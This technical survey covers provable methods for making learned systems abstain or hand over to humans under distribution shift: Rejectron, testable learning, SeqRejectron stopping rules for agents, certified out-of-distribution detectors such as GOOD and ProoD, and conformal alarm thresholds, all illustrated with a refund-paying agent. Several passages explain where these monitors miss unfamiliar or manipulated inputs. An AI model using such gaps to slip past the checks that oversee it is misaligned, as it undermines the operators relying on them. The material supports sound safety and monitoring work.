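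**Why the learner needs deployment inputs.** Suppose the shop refunds only orders whose price falls in a single unknown range, and none of the 1,000 recorded prices fell in it. The range could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between or beyond those prices. If the learner rejects every gap, it rejects practically every new request. If it accepts a gap, all of next month's requests might fall there, and the learner might get them all wrong. With a sample of next month's prices, the learner can reject only the gaps that contain more than, say, 10 of the sampled requests and answer "no" everywhere else. Since the unknown range fits into one gap, the learner makes at most 10 errors on the sample.

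**The algorithm.** Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this to any family with finite VC dimension:

1. Train *h* on the labelled records. Since the family contains the true rule, *h* can fit them all.
2. Search the family for a rule *c* that agrees with *h* on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the still-accepted deployment inputs as possible.
3. If *c* and *h* disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment sample, reject all inputs on which they disagree, including future ones, and return to step 2.
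4. Otherwise, stop.

The search in step 2 is ordinary training on an artificial data set. The data set contains each training input *n* + 1 times, with the label *h* gives it, and each accepted deployment input once, with the opposite of *h*'s label. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

Errors stay low because the true rule is itself a candidate for *c*. If the accepted inputs that *h* got wrong made up more than a share ε of the sample, the true rule would qualify as *c* in step 2 and the algorithm would continue. Rejections of ordinary requests stay low because each *c* agrees with *h* on all the training inputs. The algorithm therefore rejects none of those inputs and probably few new ones from the same source.

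For a family with VC dimension *d*, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the error on *Q* is at most 2ε\* and the rejection rate on *P* is at most ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*.

This bound is weak for the refund desk. A linear rule on nine numerical fields has a VC dimension of 10. With 100,000 requests of each kind and 95% confidence, the bound permits errors on 20% of deployment requests and rejection of 10% of ordinary ones. The rule could get every request outside the operating conditions wrong and still be far below the 20% limit. Lowering the error bound to 0.1% would take about 7.5 billion requests of each kind. A better algorithm would not solve this for every family, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families the sum of errors and rejections must be at least proportional to √(*d*/*n*). Without a shift, ordinary learning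 achieves roughly *d*/*n*.

When many deployment inputs are alike, Rejectron has an advantage over a monitor that examines requests one at a time. A fraudster who finds one wording that gets a wrongful refund can send it thousands of times. Each message may look normal, but the cluster is suspicious. A second version of the theorem covers a fixed batch of inputs that an adversary chose with full knowledge of *h*.

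Goldwasser and colleagues tried this on handwriting, training classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters. For one test, they found a misread image of each letter and added 3,000 almost identical copies of it. For another, they added capital letters. They then trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images and rejected whatever looked too much like a test image. With a suitable threshold, this kept errors low and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an abstaining classifier that doesn't use the test images when choosing what to reject, did very well on the capitals but failed on the copies. The experiment supports the general idea, but it used a simplified procedure that the theorems don't cover.

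PQ learning requires that the correct answers stay the same and that the family contains the true rule. If no classifier in the family fits the training records perfectly, the second assumption is false, but a perfect fit doesn't confirm it. If the best rule in the family is wrong on 1% of cases in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee that errors and ordinary rejections will both stay below about 3.5%. The unlabelled sample must also come from the same distribution as the later requests. The shop can test this by comparing new requests with the sample, and would have to run Rejectron again if they differ. Until it does, it has no protection against kinds of request that first appeared after the sample was taken.

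### Accepting or rejecting the whole deployment distribution

Step 2 of Rejectron can take an infeasible amount of computing even for simple families. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) made the task easier by letting the learner reject the deployment distribution as a whole. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either returns "reject" or accepts and returns a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's deployment error must be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the deployment inputs follow the training distribution, the learner must accept with probability at least 1 − δ.

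A learner of this type either certifies all 100,000 of next month's requests together or leaves them all to the staff, so it can't send only the gift card requests to a clerk and handle the rest itself.

Their most general method compares *moments*, which are averages of the input features and of products of a few features. For the shop, these would include the average price, the average number of days since delivery, and the average of price times days. If any moment differs noticeably between the deployment sample and the training distribution, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the labelled records and approves a refund when the polynomial is positive.

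This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on average in training are also close in deployment. The method applies to families in which every rule has one low-degree polynomial that is never above it and another that is never below it, with the two close together on the training distribution. The fitted polynomial is close to both in training, so it is also close to both in deployment when the moments match. Since the true rule lies between them, the fitted polynomial is close to the true rule as well. Some changes in the inputs pass the test, but they can add little error when the true rule is of this type.

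The number of moments grows quickly. With 100 features and products of up to four, there are about 4.6 million. Klivans and colleagues found a faster test for linear rules and normally distributed training inputs. Where the records determine the rule accurately, the learner checks how many deployment inputs fall in the *disagreement region*, the inputs on which rules close to the learned one give different answers. It uses moments only when almost all the training labels are the same. The running time falls from at least about *d*^(1/ε²) to *d*^O(log 1/ε), where *d* is now the number of features. For other families, a shift can make learning much slower even if the learner may reject everything. Monotone rules, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal, require time exponential in *d*, although learning them without a shift takes time exponential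 in only about √*d*.

Often no rule in the family is perfect, and the guarantee then depends on λ, the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that a single rule can reach. The learner's error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some such dependence is unavoidable. Suppose a fifth of all requests arrive between day 31 and day 60, and the shop used to approve them but now refuses them because it shortened the refund period. The requests look the same as before, so the learner accepts. But every rule is wrong about that fifth either in training or in deployment, so λ is at least 20%. The theorem still holds, but the shop needs correct answers from deployment to find out how weak the guarantee has become.

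**Neural networks.** Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for families of neural networks. The networks predict numbers instead of yes or no. For training inputs in a bounded region, the method has three stages:

1. Draw reference inputs from both training and deployment. Describe every input by its similarity to each reference input, as computed by a *kernel*, a standard mathematical measure of similarity.
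2. Fit a predictor to the labelled training records as a weighted sum of these similarities.
3. Draw fresh inputs from both distributions and check whether any weighted sum of similarities has a noticeably larger average square in deployment than in training. If so, reject.

The difference between the fitted predictor and the best one is approximately such a weighted sum. This difference is small in training, so if the deployment inputs pass the check, it is also small in deployment. The check doesn't require knowing the best predictor, because a single eigenvalue calculation covers all weighted sums at once.

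When the learner accepts, its root-mean-square error in deployment is at most the best training error in the family, plus λ, plus a small margin ε. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activations, if rare extreme values do not dominate the training distribution (a condition called hypercontractivity). For a single unit with the common ReLU activation, the time grows exponentially in 1/ε. Polynomial time can still be very long, because the number of fresh inputs the algorithm uses grows as 1/ε¹². A margin of 0.1 requires at least a trillion from each distribution. Smaller samples may suffice in practice, but then the proof doesn't apply. The algorithm also returns its own kernel predictor rather than a network from the family, and it does not certify a network that somebody has already trained.

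The basic definition requires a learner to accept when the inputs have not changed, but allows it to reject after any change, even a harmless one. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) develops learners that can accept moderate shifts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues credit that work with the first efficient algorithms for PQ learning.

### Stopping partway through a task

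An agent makes a series of decisions, and early ones affect what it sees later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended PQ learning to this case. The learner observes an expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the same expert's states in the deployment environment. The two environments have the same possible states, actions and costs, but an action may have different consequences. The learner returns a policy and a rule for when to stop. The agent should rarely stop in the training environment, and in deployment its expected cost before stopping should exceed the expert's over the same steps by at most ε.

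For the refund shop, the experts could be clerks. The shop has full records of their work with the old payment service, but for the new service it has only logs of what appeared on their screens. The new service sometimes times out, which the old one never did.

Running Rejectron separately at each step would be wasteful, since the number of recorded episodes would have to grow with the square of the number of steps. For a refund that takes 20 tool calls, this is a factor of 400. Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by judging whole episodes:

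1. Collect all policies in the family that match every recorded action, and choose any one of them as the base policy.
2. Use the deployment logs to select a small set of the others as *validators*.
3. Let the agent follow the base policy while every validator would take the same action, and stop it before the first action on which one of them differs.

If the base policy would retry a payment after a timeout but a validator would ask the bank, the agent stops at the timeout, before it can pay twice.

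Ideally, at least one validator would differ from the base policy no later than the expert's policy does. The expert's policy could be any policy that matches all the records, so the validators have to work against every such policy. Goel and colleagues show that a few validators are enough. Suppose we draw a challenger and *K* validators at random from the same collection of policies. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger is the only one to differ first from the base policy in a given episode is at most 1/(*K* + 1). The minimax theorem from game theory then gives a way of drawing validators that works against every possible challenger, including the expert.

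With *n* episodes from each environment, both the stopping rate in training and the extra cost in deployment (as a share of the largest possible cost of an episode) shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/*n*), where |Π| is the number of policies in the family. The number of steps has no further effect. For example, with a million candidate policies, 100,000 episodes from each environment and 95% confidence, the algorithm uses at most 140 validators under one choice of settings. The theorem then limits stops in the training environment to 3.9% of episodes and the extra cost in deployment to 22% of the maximum. As in PQ learning, there is no general limit on how often the agent stops in deployment.

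Many agents choose actions at random from a set of probabilities, so a validator may differ slightly from the base policy at every step. For these agents, SeqRejectron adds up the squared Hellinger distances between the two and stops once the total exceeds a threshold. If the base policy gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10% and a validator gives them 80% and 20%, each such step adds about 0.01. The guarantee is weaker for these agents, since the number of labelled episodes in the bound can grow as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε may take 32 times as many. The proven minimum grows as 1/ε³. Goel and colleagues know of no efficient way to select the validators in this case.

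Their basic guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the agent stops, which may be at a bad moment. They therefore prove a second version in which the expert takes over and all losses count until the end of the episode. On average, this prevents the agent from creating a situation that leads to large losses and then leaving the expert to deal with it.

The experiment used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. Training had no wind, while deployment had a wind to the right and a stronger initial push. In each of 20 trials, the learner had 30 labelled episodes, 30 unlabelled episodes and three validators. As Goel and colleagues raised the threshold, handovers to the expert fell steeply to almost zero without wind and much more slowly with it. They report that the method reliably detected the shift at a threshold of 2. But they selected the validators with a heuristic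 that looks for strong disagreement on the deployment episodes, not with the construction in the proof, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem. The learner had also already seen logs of expert landings in the same wind. With those limits, the results suggest that the stopping rule can work with few data on a small problem.

The theorem assumes that the family contains the expert's policy. If no policy in the family matches all the records, the assumption is false, but a match doesn't prove it true. A version for deterministic policies drops this assumption, but its guarantee worsens with the square root of the mismatch. If the best available policy departs from the expert's in 1% of episodes, the bound on stops and loss in performance is on the order of 10%, even with unlimited data.

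### What the methods demand and deliver

| Method | Data | Assumptions | Guarantee | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK | The correct answer after each "I don't know" | The family contains the true rule, which never changes | With high probability, no answer is off by more than ε, and "I don't know" replies are limited | Low for linear rules without noise; high when the learner must list a large family |
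| PQ learning with Rejectron | Labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs | The family contains the true rule, which stays the same; later inputs resemble the sample | Few wrong answers in deployment and few rejections of ordinary inputs | Fewer than 1/ε extra training runs, each of which must find the best rule in the family |
| Testable learning with distribution shift | The same as for PQ learning | A suitable training distribution; one rule does well in both training and deployment; later inputs resemble the sample | If the learner accepts, its error is close to the best the family allows; it accepts if nothing has changed | Polynomial for some families, exponential for others |
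| SeqRejectron | Full expert episodes from training and state-only ones from deployment | The family contains the expert's policy; only the consequences of actions change | Few stops in training and little extra cost before a stop in deployment | Manageable for deterministic policies if a solver for a related learning problem is available; no efficient method known for random ones |

None of these guarantees currently applies to an agent built on a large pretrained model. One obstacle is the model's size. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. If every setting counts as a candidate policy, SeqRejectron's bound for deterministic policies only limits the stopping rate to below 100% after more than 300 billion recorded episodes. Large networks often generalise much better than such counts suggest, but these proofs don't use whatever causes this.

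The algorithms also need operations that nobody can carry out exactly on a large model. Rejectron has to find a model that fits all the training data and disagrees with the current one as much as possible on the deployment sample. For a language model, every round would require another expensive training run, which might not find the best candidate. If the shop rents its model from a vendor, it has neither the weights nor the original training data, so it has no sample from *P*.

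The shop could instead apply the methods to a smaller component. It might train a decision tree on ten fields of the order record to predict whether a clerk would approve a refund, and let the agent pay only when the tree predicts approval and doesn't abstain. The guarantee would then cover the tree's decisions, whatever the language model does, provided that every payment passes through the tree. The guarantee would also require those ten fields to determine the clerk's decision. They may well be enough for late deliveries, but for damaged goods the clerk needs to see the photo.

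## Certifying that a neural network is unsure about unfamiliar inputs

The refund shop would probably use a neural network to judge damage from customers' photos. Suppose the network sorts photos into ten kinds of damage, and the shop sends a case to a clerk whenever the network's confidence is low. This works only if the network has low confidence on images unlike those it was trained on, such as a screenshot of a concert ticket. Ordinary networks often have high confidence on such images. Researchers have built modified networks whose confidence provably stays low on certain unfamiliar inputs. The value of such a proof depends on which inputs it covers.

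### Why confidence rises far from the training data

A classifier computes a score *f*ₖ, called a *logit*, for each class *k*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each e^(*f*ₖ) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The largest probability serves as the confidence, which depends only on the gaps between logits. With ten classes, a logit that leads all the others by 1 gives a confidence of 23%, a lead of 5 gives 94%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.96%.

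Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% in almost every direction, if one goes far enough. The proof has four steps:

1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The possible on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions.
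2. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. The inputs α*x* lie on a straight line, and a straight line that leaves a convex region never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them.
3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one logit pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
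4. Softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

The theorem requires only the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear function within a region. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only increases the α required.

Hein and colleagues tried this with images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN). Real pixel values have a maximum, so the multiplied images are no longer valid and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But when they moved the values back into the valid range, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images. Prices have no such maximum, so a refund network that learned from orders of up to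 €500 could be almost certain about an order for €50,000.

Networks can also be overconfident on less extreme inputs. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, averaged 95% confidence on test photos from that set and 80% on photos of house numbers. The theorem doesn't cover language models, because their attention layers are not linear within regions, but their confidence may be no better.

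### Detectors without a guarantee

The usual remedy is to compute a score from the trained network and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the softmax confidence. *Energy* uses the logarithm of the sum of the e^(*f*ₖ), which also reflects how large the logits are. For example, the logits 12, 2 and 2 give the same confidence as 3, −7 and −7, but the logarithm is about 12 for the first set and 3 for the second. The lower value suggests an unfamiliar input. Other detectors use the *features*, the numbers the network computes just before the logits. The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) measures how far an input's features lie from those of the most similar training examples. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary.

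*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares 17 detectors on three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar photos came from five other datasets, two similar to ImageNet ("near") and three less similar ("far"). The table gives averages over the three networks. Missed-detection rates are measured with the threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | AUROC, all five datasets | Missed, all five | Missed, SSB-Hard (near) | Missed, iNaturalist (far) |
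|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.81 | 66% | 83% | 52% |
| Energy | 0.74 | 70% | 86% | 64% |
| KNN | 0.83 | 63% | 89% | 57% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 63% | 85% | 48% |
| Mahalanobis++ (features scaled to equal length) | 0.88 | 47% | 78% | 22% |
| MahaVar | 0.89 | 45% | 76% | 16% |

MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's own method, also uses the variance of an input's distances to the class averages, because a familiar photo tends to lie close to one class and far from the others. Even MahaVar missed three quarters of the unfamiliar photos in SSB-Hard. If it did as well on the refund shop's requests as it did on average here, each month it would catch about 55 of the 100 outside requests and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

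The ranking of detectors also depends on the setting. ASH-S, which removes small activations and rescales the rest, was among the best on one of the three networks, but its AUROC on the other two was 0.23, far worse than guessing. In the CIFAR-100 results listed in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), energy is slightly ahead of KNN on near datasets (0.809 against 0.802) and behind it on far ones (0.798 against 0.824). On retinal images, *MARVEL* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for softmax confidence and about 0.7 for both KNN and Mahalanobis, all applied to a network trained with the paper's own method. But in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), Mahalanobis did better than softmax confidence on clearly unfamiliar images. One would expect these differences if no detector works for every kind of unfamiliar input. The shop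 would have to compare detectors on its own network and photos.

Even then, the comparison could mislead. Some detectors learn from examples of unfamiliar data, and engineers usually test them on further examples from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of the apparent benefit remains when the test uses a dataset that the detector has never seen. They used 11 ImageNet networks and six kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100. A linear detector fitted to the networks' features had these average AUROCs:

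| Networks trained on | Tested on the same unfamiliar dataset | Tested on a new unfamiliar dataset | Score that uses no unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-100, learning from unfamiliar examples made detection of other unfamiliar images worse than using no such examples. Lee and Kang explain this geometrically, using an arrow from the average familiar input to the average input of each unfamiliar dataset. A linear detector learns the direction of the average arrow for the unfamiliar datasets it trains on. On a new dataset, it loses separation equal to the length of that dataset's arrow times (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between that arrow and the average one. The loss is zero when the two point the same way and total when they are at right angles. On the ImageNet networks, the predicted and measured losses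 of separation had a correlation of 0.975.

Choosing a single constant on one designated validation dataset caused practically no such inflation. Kim and Yoon tuned MahaVar this way, so the problem probably doesn't affect their results. It could affect a refund monitor that learned from gift-card requests, so the shop should test the monitor on concert tickets as well as more gift cards.

### Adding a model of unfamiliar data

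Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, changed the classifier so that its confidence has to fall far from the training data. They combined an ordinary network with two density models. One estimates how common an input is among familiar data, *p*(*x*|in), and the other how common it is among unfamiliar data, *p*(*x*|out). For *M* classes, the probability of class *y* is

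*p*(*y*|*x*) = [*p*(*y*|*x*, in) *p*(*x*|in) + (λ/*M*) *p*(*x*|out)] / [*p*(*x*|in) + λ *p*(*x*|out)],

where *p*(*y*|*x*, in) is the ordinary network's probability and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. Where familiar data dominate, the result is close to the ordinary network's answer. Where unfamiliar data dominate, every class gets a probability close to 1/*M*. The class with the highest probability stays the same, so the change affects only the confidence.

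Let *r* be the weighted density ratio, *p*(*x*|in) / (λ *p*(*x*|out)). Since the ordinary network's probability can't exceed 1, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by λ *p*(*x*|out) gives

confidence ≤ (*r* + 1/*M*) / (*r* + 1).

For ten classes and *r* = 0.01, the confidence is at most (0.01 + 0.1)/1.01, or about 11%, even if the ordinary network's confidence is 100%. For *r* = 1 the limit is 55%, and for *r* = 100 it is 99%.

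To make *r* shrink far from the data, Meinke and Hein built each density model from 100 bell curves and kept every curve for unfamiliar data at least twice as wide as the widest one for familiar data. Narrow bell curves fall off faster than wide ones, so *r* approaches zero as the distance grows. Suppose there is only one measurement, λ is 1, and each model has one curve centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar data and 2 for unfamiliar data. At a distance of 2 from the centre, *r* is 0.45 and the confidence is at most 38%. At a distance of 4, *r* is 0.005 and the confidence is at most 10.4%. The ReLU network's own confidence may still approach 100% far from the data, but the formula gives it almost no weight there.

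The same reasoning covers a whole ball of inputs with radius *R*. One computes the familiar density as if every familiar curve's centre were closer by *R*, and the unfamiliar density as if every unfamiliar curve's centre were farther away by *R*. The resulting *r* limits the confidence everywhere in the ball.

Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise for each of five datasets and certified the largest ball around each image in which their classifier's confidence stayed at or below 1.1 times 1/*M*, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched the same balls for images that would fool other classifiers. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they found an image in every ball that it classified with higher confidence than its median for familiar photos. Their method raised test error slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.6% to 5.8%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 25.9%.

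The bound follows from the trained model's parameters and needs no assumption about next month's photos. The shop makes a bridge assumption when it claims that its outside photos will fall where *r* is small. The engineers can compute *r* for the outside photos they have collected, but not for kinds they haven't thought of. Random noise is also about the easiest unfamiliar input to recognise, and customers don't send pictures of it with refund requests.

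### Limiting confidence around unfamiliar images

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020, *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*) sought guarantees that hold around real images. Their method, GOOD, covers every image whose pixel values differ from those of an unfamiliar image by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses *interval bound propagation* to bound how far the logits could move.

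Suppose ε is 0.01 and two pixels have values *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3. Then *a* can range from 0.49 to 0.51 and *b* from 0.29 to 0.31. A ReLU unit that computes 2*a* − *b* is largest when *a* is largest and *b* is smallest, so its output lies between 0.67 and 0.73. These limits become the input to the next layer, and the calculation repeats until it reaches the logits. If no logit can exceed another by more than 1, and there are ten classes, then confidence is at most 23% for every image in the ball. For one photo of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, GOOD gave a limit of 22.7%.

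The limits are always valid but can be much too wide, because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose two units both output *a*, which can vary over a range 0.02 wide, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method allows anything from −0.02 to 0.02. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used fairly shallow networks and trained them to keep the computed limits low around images from a collection of 50 million. Some of those images showed the familiar classes, so for CIFAR-10 they also trained a version that enforces the limits on only the easiest 80% of images in each batch.

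Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided the restriction on the classifier. Their system, ProoD, has a separate small network, the *discriminator*, that estimates the probability *p*(in|*x*) that an input is familiar. An ordinary classifier of any size supplies the class probabilities, and the combined result for *K* classes is

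*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*, in) *p*(in|*x*) + (1/*K*)(1 − *p*(in|*x*)).

Only the discriminator needs interval bounds. If they show that *p*(in|*x*) stays below 0.2 throughout a ball, then with ten classes the confidence there is at most 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 28%, whatever the classifier outputs. Meinke and colleagues also forced the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative, which makes confidence approach 1/*K* far from the data. They proved this under a condition that held in every case they checked.

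Both projects report a *guaranteed AUROC*, the share of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the network's confidence on the familiar image is higher than the proven limit on its confidence anywhere in the ball around the unfamiliar one. An ordinary network scores 0 because it has no proven limit. The unfamiliar test images came from datasets not used for training.

| Method and familiar images | ε | Accuracy (ordinary training) | Guaranteed AUROC |
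|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.7% (99.4%) | 0.78 for clothing, 0.03 for letters |
| GOOD, house numbers | 0.03 | 96.3% (95.5%) | 0.97 for CIFAR-100 photos |
| GOOD (80% version), CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1% (90.1%) | 0.42 for CIFAR-100 photos, 0.38 for house numbers |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 95.0% (95.0%) | 0.53 for house numbers |
| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 77.2% (77.4%) | 0.17 for CIFAR-10 photos, 0.20 for house numbers |
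| ProoD, nine kinds of animals from ImageNet | 0.01 | 97.3% (96.3%) | 0.58 for flowers, 0.67 for aircraft |

GOOD appears to lose no accuracy on CIFAR-10 only because the comparison network had the same shallow design. The ordinary network in the ProoD experiments reached 95% accuracy. ProoD is much more accurate than GOOD, but its guarantees are modest, especially with 100 classes.

A monitor also needs a threshold, and the results are worse once one is set. When Meinke and colleagues set it so that 95% of familiar images pass, neither ProoD nor any other method they knew of could prove a useful limit on the missed-detection rate under such small changes. This can happen even when the guaranteed AUROC is well above zero, because the proven confidence limits for most unfamiliar images can still be higher than the confidence of the least certain familiar ones. A certificate that gives only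 the guaranteed AUROC would omit this failure.

### Larger networks and newer guarantees

ProoD's discriminator had five layers, not counting pooling layers, and took up 11 MB, which is fewer than 3 million parameters at 32 bits each. A language model with a billion parameters has more than 300 times as many. The network that GOOD used for CIFAR-10 took up 135 MB. These networks date from 2020 and 2021, so their sizes don't establish how large a network engineers can verify in 2026. Anyone who offers the shop a certificate should have to state the network's size and type, the radius, and the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeded.

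More exact verification could have raised ProoD's guaranteed AUROC by at most 0.014. Meinke and colleagues attacked their own system, and the AUROC under attack never differed from the guaranteed one by more than that. The discriminator itself was too weak to support a much higher guarantee. Stronger verification might still help indirectly by letting engineers use a larger and more accurate discriminator.

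A newer kind of guarantee concerns the geometry of the features. Kim and Yoon prove that familiar inputs have a higher variance of class distances than unfamiliar ones if the features of each class lie close to the class average, the averages are equally far apart, and the unfamiliar input's features point sufficiently far away from all of them. Under these conditions, variance alone would separate the two kinds of input perfectly, but on the ImageNet tests it had an AUROC of only 0.60. Part of the difference may arise because the practical version omits a centring step that the proof uses, but the conditions clearly don't describe these networks and images well. One of the three networks can't meet them, since 1,000 equally spaced averages require at least 999 features and it has 768. Engineers can check how closely the familiar classes cluster, but they can check the direction of unfamiliar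 features only for the unfamiliar inputs they have.

### Unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones

The main objection to these certificates is that they cover the wrong inputs. Meinke and Hein's bound is strong far from the data, and GOOD and ProoD cover small balls around images that somebody has already identified as unfamiliar. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Meinke and Hein's method gave no useful guarantee in their tests, which included images much closer to the familiar ones. Their own method, GOOD, has a similar weakness. Its digit network had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary letters, but a guaranteed AUROC of only 0.03. Some letters look almost like digits, and with ε at 0.3 an attacker can change many pixels noticeably.

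The balls are also tiny. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a ball with ε = 0.01 contains about 10^−5219 of all possible images. This comparison is too pessimistic because real photos fill only a small part of that space. Still, two photos of the same broken vase would usually differ by more than 0.01 in at least one pixel, so a certificate for one wouldn't cover the other. The results on new datasets suggest that some protection carries over to similar unfamiliar photos, but this evidence is statistical and applies only if future photos resemble the tested ones.

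For text, it isn't clear what counts as a small change. "I paid by card" and "I paid by gift card" differ by one word, but that word may decide whether the agent has any authority over the refund. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and engineers could in principle apply interval bounds to those numbers. But a region around a word's numbers that is small enough to give a useful bound might contain no other word, so the certificate would cover only the exact sentence tested.

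The certificates are more useful against deliberate manipulation. Suppose the shop has collected 500 screenshots and stock photos that fraudsters have submitted. ProoD might certify that confidence stays below the alarm threshold for 300 of them, no matter how a fraudster alters each pixel within ±0.01. An outsider with the weights can check this by repeating the calculation. The certificate doesn't cover a genuine photo of a cracked phone that the customer bought from another shop. If the shop sells the same model, nothing in the photo shows that the phone was bought elsewhere, so the shop has to check its order records.

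## Setting the alarm threshold

Certified and ordinary detectors both give each request a score, and the shop must choose how high a score should stop a payment. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets this threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a known limit. It works with any score and doesn't require knowing how the scores are distributed.

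### A threshold from 999 ordinary requests

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply the method to detectors of unfamiliar inputs. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the refund shop would proceed as follows:

1. Train the detector and then leave it unchanged.
2. Draw 999 ordinary requests that played no part in the training, and compute their scores. A higher score means a less familiar request.
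3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm on every new request that scores above the threshold.

With *n* calibration cases and a target of α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up to a whole number. Here *k* = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. With fewer than 99 cases at this α, *k* is larger than *n*, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

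This works because a new ordinary request sets off an alarm only if its score is among the ten highest when combined with the 999 others. If its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, the chance of an alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower this chance.

The ranks are equally likely if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the new case with any calibration case wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. Exchangeability fails if the shop calibrates on its training requests, because detectors tend to give lower scores to requests they were trained on. It also fails if next month's ordinary requests differ from last month's, so it is a bridge assumption. The shop can check it only once new requests arrive, by having clerks examine a random sample and count the false alarms. The number of alarms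 alone isn't enough, since an increase could also mean that more outside requests are arriving.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn, and the shop has only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual rate for a single set, which is Beta(10, 990) here if there are no ties. In nine out of ten sets, the rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%. If the engineers use the 995th smallest score instead, the rate has about a 97% chance of being at most 1%, but the monitor will probably miss more outside requests.

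### How many alarms are real

The guarantee doesn't cover the missed-detection rate. A monitor that gave every request a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it would miss 99% of the outside requests. The shop can estimate its missed-detection rate only for the kinds of outside request it has collected.

Suppose tests on those requests suggest that the monitor detects 90% of outside requests. In a month, it would raise about 999 false alarms on the 99,900 ordinary requests and 90 true ones on the 100 outside requests. Only about 8% of the alarms would be real, and ten outside requests would pass unflagged. A clerk who sees 11 false alarms for every real one may well start to approve flagged requests without reading them.

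The share is this low because outside requests are rare. If they made up 10% of the traffic, the same monitor would raise 9,000 true alarms and 900 false ones.

Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Each request gets a *p-value*, which is the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own, plus one, all divided by *n* + 1. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest of the *m* p-values is at most *k*/*m* times the permitted share, and flags the *k* requests with the smallest p-values.

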